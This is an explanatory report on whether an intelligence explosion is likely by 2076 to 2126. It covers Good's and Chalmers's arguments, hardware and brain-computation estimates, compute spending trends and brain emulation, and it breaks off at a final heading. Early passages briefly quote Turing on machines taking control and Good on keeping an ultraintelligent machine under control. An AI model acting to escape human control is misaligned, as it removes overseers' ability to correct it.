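# Whether a technological singularity is likely within 50 to 100 years, and whether it could be slowed or stopped

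## What the claim says and where it came from

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligent machines improve machines, and intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. The idea depends on a feedback loop in which people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, that machine builds a better one, and after a few rounds people no longer set the pace of progress. Many writers have argued, mostly from trends in computer hardware and progress in brain science, that this is likely within 50 to 100 years. Counting from 2026, that means by some year between 2076 and 2126.

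### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no proper value, often because it grows without limit as it approaches that point. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word may be his own or von Neumann's, and the remark is not about intelligent machines.

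In 1951, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline dates the first version of the feedback argument to 1959, in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) thought that once engineers had a machine with the potential intelligence of a lizard, a much larger budget would probably get them to that of a human baby, and slightly more money to that of a baby Newton. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, which he expected to lead to an "explosive development in science".

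*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

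In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied a step that Good had left out. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed that machine, it can produce something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This step makes the argument valid, but it leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to appear. Most of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

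Some people at the time objected that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that anyone able to build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to be fluent in ordinary language. That description fits the leading AI systems of 2026 fairly well, but the rest of the paper was speculative.

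The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that without superhuman intelligence the world would just get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge chose the word because existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

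Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his timing on the steady progress of hardware over the previous few decades. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. He believed that if a singularity was possible, no government could prevent it.

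The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which relied on long exponential trends in computing and set the date at 2045.

### Three senses of the word

By then people were using the word "singularity" in several senses, and Chalmers separates three. In the loose sense, a singularity is any situation in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, with or without intelligent machines. Ulam's report fits this sense. In the very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense, which lies between these two, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. It doesn't require that anything become infinite or that the machines also get faster.

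From here on, this report uses "singularity" in the core sense. The distinction matters because evidence for the loose sense is much easier to find. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description fits the loose sense, but whether it fits the core sense depends on how much machines, rather than people, are now driving the improvement.

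Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as an average person across intellectual work. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the most capable person. Chalmers suggests it would surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse.

### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time stays constant. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the example of bacteria with warmth and unlimited food, which double every few hours, so that one becomes two, then four, then eight. A computer whose speed doubles every two years would be 32 times as fast after ten years, about 1,000 times as fast after twenty and about a million times as fast after forty. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time D reaches N₀ × 2^(t/D) after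 time t. This number becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date on the curve is fundamentally different from the others.

A quantity can reach infinity on a definite date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Yudkowsky (1996), a young enthusiast who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a compact example on the Extropians mailing list. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines with human ability take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They now get through two years' work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

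2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and the remaining infinity of doublings fits into about a day and a half.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = aN, where the rate of growth is proportional to the size N. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of the size, dN/dt = aN², the solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), which becomes infinite at the date T. At any moment before T, the next doubling takes half the remaining time.

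Human population once seemed to behave this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted such a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was then doubling about every 30 years. The formula implied that the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, and that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The reasoning resembles the argument for a singularity. It assumed that because people, unlike bacteria, can think, a larger population would find better ways to support itself and so grow even faster. The formula held until the 1990s, then failed.

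Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek, with social, biological or ecological limits taking over well before the date. A curve of this kind can fit two thousand years of data and still be unreliable for its last few decades, because something in the real process has to change before the curve reaches infinity.

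Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence. But he argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a feedback loop could still carry machines far past people before it reached them. An intelligence explosion in the core sense requires only that machines get far past people, and growth that stayed exponential could also achieve this, given time.

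### The dated forecasts

Several of these writers gave dates for the singularity. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky estimated 2021 from the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces the passage. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that he no longer endorses the estimate.

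| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by 2000 | 35 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | 25 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | 40 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI, probability "somewhere over one-half" | before 2100 | 90 |

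The rows do not all describe the same event. Chalmers's date is for human-level AI, which comes before a singularity, and he added that he would be surprised to see even that within three decades (before about 2040). The other four are forecasts of machines beyond the human level, or of the upheaval such machines would cause.

"Within 50 to 100 years" is a weaker claim than the first four because it rules out less. Anything that happens by 2045 also happens by 2126, so a singularity by the later date is at least as likely as one by the earlier date. An intelligence explosion in 2090 would prove Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil all wrong about the date, but it would be 64 years from now, still inside the longer range. The failure of an early date therefore does little damage to the weaker claim. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have both passed, which is evidence against their methods of dating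 more than against a singularity.

A claim with a deadline in 2126 is hard to refute within the lifetime of anyone who makes it, so its support has to come from the argument for it rather than from a record of correct predictions. The claim is still bolder than the one Chalmers defends in his formal argument, where human-level AI could take centuries and each further stage could take decades.

### The argument in four steps

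Chalmers's version has three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person; and if there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. He argues for each premise separately and assumes, for simplicity, that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems.

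For a question about dates it helps to divide the argument differently, because the evidence about hardware is of another kind from the evidence about how to make hardware intelligent:

1. **Computing power.** Computers reach the capacity that human-level thought requires, at a price somebody will pay.
2. **Human-level AI.** Somebody finds a way to turn that capacity into human-level intelligence, by copying the brain or by other methods.
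3. **Feedback.** Human-level machines improve machines, and the improvements come fast enough and are large enough to lead to superintelligence.
4. **No stop.** No disaster, shortage or decision halts the process on the way.

The first two steps are easily confused, and early forecasters tended to confuse them. Replying to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that "Computer power does not equal smartness", and Chalmers likewise thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. On that view, a hardware trend can be used to estimate when step 1 will be complete, but it is little help in dating step 2. Vinge partly agreed. He expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only on hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

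Hanson had also raised the central doubt about step 3, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted. He suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky answered that faster computers alone would more than make up for any such difficulty, which assumes that computer speed keeps doubling for the same amount of work.

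Step 4 covers defeaters, which Chalmers calls situational when they consist of bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war, and motivational when people or machines do not want to build such systems or when they prevent others from doing so. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then conclude little more than that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. For example, if each improvement in machine intelligence is harder than the last, step 3 is false, and the difficulty does not count as a defeater. Some cases are unclear, and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could be classed either way.

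The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. If each of four steps has an 80 percent chance, the whole chain has only about a 41 percent chance. All the steps must also fit within the period. If human-level AI arrived as late as 2100, the feedback would have 26 years left before the end of the longer range. But a singularity could also come about another way. Vinge thought that enhancing people with computers might well be easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch, and such a route could succeed even if step 2 failed.

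## How fast computing grows, and when it matches the brain

The argument for a singularity starts by estimating the year in which an affordable computer will match the human brain. This requires three numbers: how much computing power a given sum of money buys today, how fast that amount grows, and how much computing power the brain has. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about these numbers.

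### From Moore's law to computation per dollar

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and afterwards lengthened it to two, the figure quoted in *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Many writers use 18 months. The economist Arnold Kling cites work by Ilkka Tuomi that found a longer interval, perhaps closer to three years. Over 50 years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of about ten billion, while one that doubles every three years grows by a factor of about 100,000.

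Comparing computers with the brain requires measuring computation per dollar rather than transistors per chip. The two rose together for several decades. According to a post from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, computing power grows 60 percent a year, doubling about every 18 months.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends this trend in both directions. Looking back, he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy over about a century and found steady growth through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He concluded that when one technology runs out, another takes over. Looking forward, he expected the growth rate itself to rise. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to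 W, and that computers help to produce knowledge, so that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that

dW/dt = cW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also speeds up the work, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW. When N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate cN, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. This is double exponential growth. It stays finite on every date, unlike the curve that von Foerster fitted to world population, but it soon leaves ordinary exponential growth far behind.

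Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends on that shrinking doubling time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, and each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity at this second point. As AI Impacts objects, it is unclear why a billionfold excess should be the threshold, or why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform the world.

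The forecast also requires growth in computing to accelerate dramatically. Kurzweil allows about 13 years for the 30 doublings from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, or roughly five months each. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) accepts much of the case for a singularity but warns that Kurzweil's plots may partly reflect the selection of data.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Researchers can't measure the brain's computing speed directly, so they estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work. An operation is roughly one addition or multiplication.

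The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals between its nerve cells. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. If the average cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. A computer might need between one and 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The number of operations per signal is the weakest part of the estimate, because it depends on how much of the chemistry inside a nerve cell matters to thought.

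The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided this problem by starting from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could imitate. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Other researchers scaled up from the auditory system in the same way. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per gram as the retina, and that the programs do everything the retina does.

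Hutter reports that three methods of estimating the brain's computing power all give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶: counting, scaling up from simulations of small brain parts, and comparing speech recognition programs with the auditory cortex. He takes these figures from Kurzweil's book, so they do not independently support it. Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ for a machine that performs the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ as his most conservative figure.

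The fullest review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 percent. One reason for the upper figure is a physical limit on erasing information. Erasing a bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain computes by erasing bits, as ordinary computers do, it cannot perform many more operations per second than that.

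Carlsmith's upper figure is ten million times Moravec's. All these estimates are of the computing power needed to match what the brain does. A computer that copied a particular brain in fine detail might need far more.

### Ten orders of magnitude and a hundred years

Exponential growth makes even a ten-million-fold uncertainty much less serious for a forecast. Vinge reported on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held in August 1992 under the title "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". A minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would catch up in ten to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do much more than people generally believe, so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

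A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. Depending on the doubling time, hardware would catch up in these years:

| Gap in 1992 | Doublings | At 18 months each | At two years each | At three years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 10 | 2007 | 2012 | 2022 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 33 | 2042 | 2058 | 2092 |

The bottom row corresponds to waits of 50, 66 and 100 years. Even with the participants' highest estimates of the brain's computing power and Tuomi's slow doubling time, hardware matches the brain within a century of the workshop. Each further factor of ten in the estimate adds only five to ten years. This is the best reason for preferring a horizon of 50 to 100 years to Kurzweil's 40, since the longer range allows for very large errors about the brain. But the calculation assumes that the doublings continue for the whole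 period, and Vinge thought that if the larger estimate of the gap was right, hardware might level off long before closing it.

On one way of counting, the gap has closed faster than any cell of the bottom row allows. In June 1993 the fastest supercomputer in the world, made by the same Thinking Machines Corporation, ran at about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Ten orders of magnitude above that is about 6 × 10²⁰. *Trends in AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data center in November 2026, with the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the site can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹. The two machines are not strictly comparable, because the older figure is for more precise arithmetic and a data center is not one computer in the ordinary sense.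 A bigger difference is the cost, which Epoch AI puts at $35 billion in capital for a site less than half as large. Much of the gap closed because companies became willing to spend sums that nobody would have spent on a computer in 1992.

### How Moore's law slowed

When Vinge (2005) gave a talk that treated a leveling off as one possible future, people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for at least ten years. Part of the trend was already failing. Transistors had used proportionally less power as they shrank, a regularity called Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could run chips faster without overheating them. This stopped working in the early 2000s. A reader commenting on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that Intel's fastest processor had gone from 3.0 to 3.8 gigahertz between November 2002 and November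 2004, a rise of about a quarter when speed should have doubled.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. Twenty years later the slowdown had spread. An MIT Technology Review analysis, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), reports that Moore's law has slowed, Dennard scaling has ended, and the trends in energy efficiency, magnetic storage and optical fiber have also weakened. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* treats the end of exponential cost reductions as a pivotal change for the economy, though not the end of progress in computing. Sustaining the remaining trend also takes a growing research effort.

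None of this brings computing near the limits of physics. The same analysis puts current computing speed about 35 orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum. At one doubling every two years, reaching that maximum would take more than 230 years. The obstacles within the next century are therefore engineering and money, and neither implies a definite date when progress must stop.

AI chips have so far avoided the worst of the slowdown. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, work that splits easily among thousands of small processors. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100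 of 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI calculates as 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also growth of 49 percent a year, over about nine years.

So computation per dollar for AI is growing somewhat more slowly than the historical 60 percent, and far from the continual acceleration that Kurzweil's law requires. The best value Epoch AI records is 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The table shows what chips matching each estimate of the brain's computing power would cost at that price, and when the cost would fall to $1,000 at the recent rate of growth and at half that rate.

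| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Cost of the chips in 2026 | $1,000 at the recent rate | $1,000 at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | $400 | already | already |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | $4,000 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, lower) | $44,000 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, higher) | $44 million | 2054 | 2081 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith, probably more than enough) | $4.4 billion | 2065 | 2104 |

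These costs are for chips running at peak speed and exclude buildings, memory and electricity. The $1,000 price is arbitrary, and an employer who pays a skilled worker $100,000 a year would not wait for the price to fall that far. In every row, $1,000 of chips matches the brain before 2126, and at the recent rate it does so before 2076. On the lower estimates, a small business could already afford enough chips to match the brain.

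The delay is longer for Kurzweil's own criterion for the singularity, which is that $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations per second. If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, that will happen in about 2094 instead of the mid-2040s. At half that rate, it will happen in the 2160s.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Forecasters often cite a trend that is much faster than the one in chip prices. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the yearly improvement in chips. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute, and more compute per dollar accounts for only about a fifth.

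Although chips can keep getting cheaper for a long time, computing budgets cannot keep multiplying. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to *Media Monitor*, six of the largest data center operators are on course to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 total, and they are adding capacity faster than the electrical grid can supply power. If their spending kept doubling every year, it would reach $5.6 trillion in 2029, nearly 5 percent of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion a year, and would exceed that entire output by 2034.

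A single training run has more room to grow, because it can take a larger share of the total. If a run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach 3 percent of world output after about six and a half years. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030, which is consistent with this arithmetic. They could not continue through 2040 unless AI first made the world economy many times larger.

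Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, training compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about ten million, compared with about 50 at the rate of chip improvement. Some slowing may have begun. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. They also found signs of further slowing since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

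Algorithmic progress is the other contribution, and it needs neither new chips nor larger budgets. A method that trains an equally good model with a third of the computation has the same effect as having three times as many chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review of the estimates, lists three similar ones. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed at a fourfold gain each year, and a study of prices implied a threefold gain.

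That study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. The threefold figure is what remains after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from using more expensive models, so the best scores overstate what a dollar can buy.

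Other estimates are much lower or much higher than these. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year, counting only improvements with the data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be 60-fold, based on how fast the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability falls. That rate includes catching up, which is easier than getting there first because later developers can use better data and know that the goal is reachable. The lower and middle estimates are therefore more relevant to forecasting the most advanced systems.

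If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the combined effect equals a 15-fold increase in computation each year. If training budgets grew only as fast as the economy, the increase would be about 4.5-fold. That would still be very fast compared with Moore's law, if algorithmic progress did not depend on the growing stock of chips available for experiments.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

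Whether budgets keep growing depends on whether customers want enough of what the computers produce. Quiggin raised this question in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book. He accepted that computers might become 1,000 times as fast in 20 years and asked what people would do with them. They might mostly do what they already did. Computing would then become nearly free, its contribution to economic growth would fade to zero, and the rest of the economy would continue to grow at its own slow pace. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, and each would then start to improve as fast as computers do. This had happened in communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent.

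The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls by a factor of k and the elasticity is e, use rises by a factor of kᵉ and total spending changes by a factor of kᵉ⁻¹. For a thousandfold fall in price, an elasticity of 0.9 halves spending, 1.1 doubles it, and 1.5 multiplies it by about 32. Only an elasticity very close to one keeps computing's share of the economy steady, which is why Quiggin called the result a knife-edge. He put the elasticity slightly above one.

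Quiggin also thought it might stay there, because in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement may require multiplying computing power. Even exponential growth in computing would then yield only steady gains. He concluded that the singularity was probably not near, but that computing might still spread widely enough to produce unprecedented economic growth.

He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November with a new introduction that applied the question to the AI boom. If AI transforms a few fields such as programming and mathematics but changes most others little, he expects most of the money invested in giant data centers to be lost. He considers this outcome slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but says nobody can be sure.

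As evidence, he linked to Kedrosky (2026), *Chart of the Day*. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and token prices had fallen 13-fold in a year, but spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace that many developers use, had stopped growing. If spending is flat while prices fall, use must be rising as fast as prices fall, which implies an elasticity of about one. Kedrosky instead interprets the flat spending as an elasticity falling toward zero, but at zero, spending would fall as fast as prices. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, also finds an elasticity near one, because Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years earlier, but prices have fallen almost as fast.

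Other data suggest faster growth. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that among businesses whose spending the finance company Ramp tracks, token prices fell 43 percent while use rose 11-fold and spending rose nearly fivefold. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

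These figures are not enough to determine the elasticity, which is how much use responds to price when nothing else changes. Over the same years, the models also became much more capable and many businesses bought them for the first time, so some of the 11-fold rise would have happened at constant prices. The measurements do show that an elasticity far below one is unlikely for now, and that spending could stall within a year or two if the elasticity stays close to one.

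A deeper problem with using such data to forecast a singularity is that they reflect demand in 2026, which is for machines that do only some kinds of work. A machine that could do any intellectual job would compete for all the world's wages for such work, and the elasticity of demand for its services might be very different from today's. Quiggin grants this when he writes that superintelligent agents would grow to take over the economy. His argument is therefore strongest as a warning about the period before AI reaches the human level. If sales disappoint during that period, budgets will stop multiplying, and progress will slow to the pace of improvements in chips and algorithms.

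### Hardware and software

Hanson's objection that computer power is not smartness applies to this whole calculation. Kurzweil accepted the point, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and thought that research would keep pace with the hardware. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the two rates of progress in years.

One of Quiggin's readers wrote in 2005, "There is no Moore's Law for software quality". Another pointed out that computers had become several orders of magnitude faster since the late 1980s, yet usable speech recognition was still far off. Vinge's talk of the same year included a half-serious law that software's usefulness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

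A third reader drew the opposite lesson from speech recognition, where hardware had held back the software. The automated telephone systems that banks had begun to use in 2005 relied on methods that researchers had demonstrated 20 years earlier, when the necessary memory and processing power cost too much. Vinge suspected that hardware had also held back neural networks, and said that computing was entering an era in which "the hardware may be up to the promise".

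He was right about neural networks. Their designers write a general procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's output matches examples, instead of writing rules for recognizing speech or translating a sentence. The procedure works better with more data and computation. Speech recognition, the skeptics' chosen example, became reliable this way during the 2010s. Epoch AI now describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

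This success removed one form of the objection. Nobody had to discover the brain's algorithms before machines could do much of what brains do, because computers could do a large part of the search for good software. Hardware trends are therefore better evidence of when human-level AI will arrive than critics allowed in 2005.

Human-level AI does not necessarily arrive when the lines cross, because the brain estimates describe the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one can take vastly more. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists on its summary page, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many as the brain. If that estimate of the brain is right, AI no longer lacked raw computation, but a person still learned many things from far fewer examples than the model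 needed.

Epoch AI has found that better algorithms and more training compute contributed comparably to past improvements in AI, and people had to invent those algorithms. The returns to scale also look more like Vinge's logarithm than like Moore's law. Since late 2024, Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen linearly by about 14 points a year, while training compute has grown fivefold each year. The index's units are arbitrary, so linear growth could still represent accelerating usefulness. But if steady gains require multiplying compute, they would slow markedly once budgets stopped growing rapidly, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

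## What brain science adds to the case

Brain science could help turn computing power into human-level intelligence (step 2 of the argument) in two ways. Researchers could work out how the brain sees, remembers and plans, and engineers could then write software that uses the same principles. Or researchers could copy a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original, which is called whole brain emulation. This would not require anyone to understand how the whole brain works.

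Kurzweil relied mostly on the first method. AI Impacts reports that in 2005 he believed the resolution of brain scanning tools was doubling every year, databases of brain data were growing about as fast, and working models came soon after the data. He therefore expected the software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. Chalmers used the second method to argue that human-level AI is possible at all.

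### The emulation argument

Chalmers sets out three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers concludes from three premises that human-level AI will follow unless something prevents it. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain. For the second premise, he reasons that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could in principle emulate a brain by simulating its smallest parts. For the third, he argues that a successful emulation would behave much as a person does, and he counts any system that does so as human-level AI.

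Several older arguments against AI, if sound, would refute one of these premises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A mathematician can see that the statement is true, they said, so the human mind cannot be such a set of rules. A common reply is that the mathematician must first know the rules are consistent, and people may be unable to know that about the rules of their own minds. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if this is right, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. The argument for a singularity doesn't require that device to be an ordinary computer.

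Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that people do not think by applying explicit rules to symbols, which is how most AI programs of the time worked. Chalmers answers similarly that the brain may still be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple units, and that people can build those too. His answer looks even more convincing now than in 2010, because the leading AI systems are such networks.

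John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a computer might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese, and answers them well without understanding them. Chalmers disagrees with them about minds, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behavior. A machine that designs better machines has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

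One objection remains after these replies, which is that human-level AI may be impossible if some non-physical part of the mind affects what the brain does and nobody can reproduce it artificially. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that it influences behavior in a way no machine could copy. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

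His second argument does not depend on copying brains. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, or that it needed a history too complex to repeat.

Brain emulation alone would stop at the human level, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers still expects emulation to help bring about a singularity, since emulated people could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could modify them or study them in ways that are impossible with a living brain.

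### The 2008 roadmap

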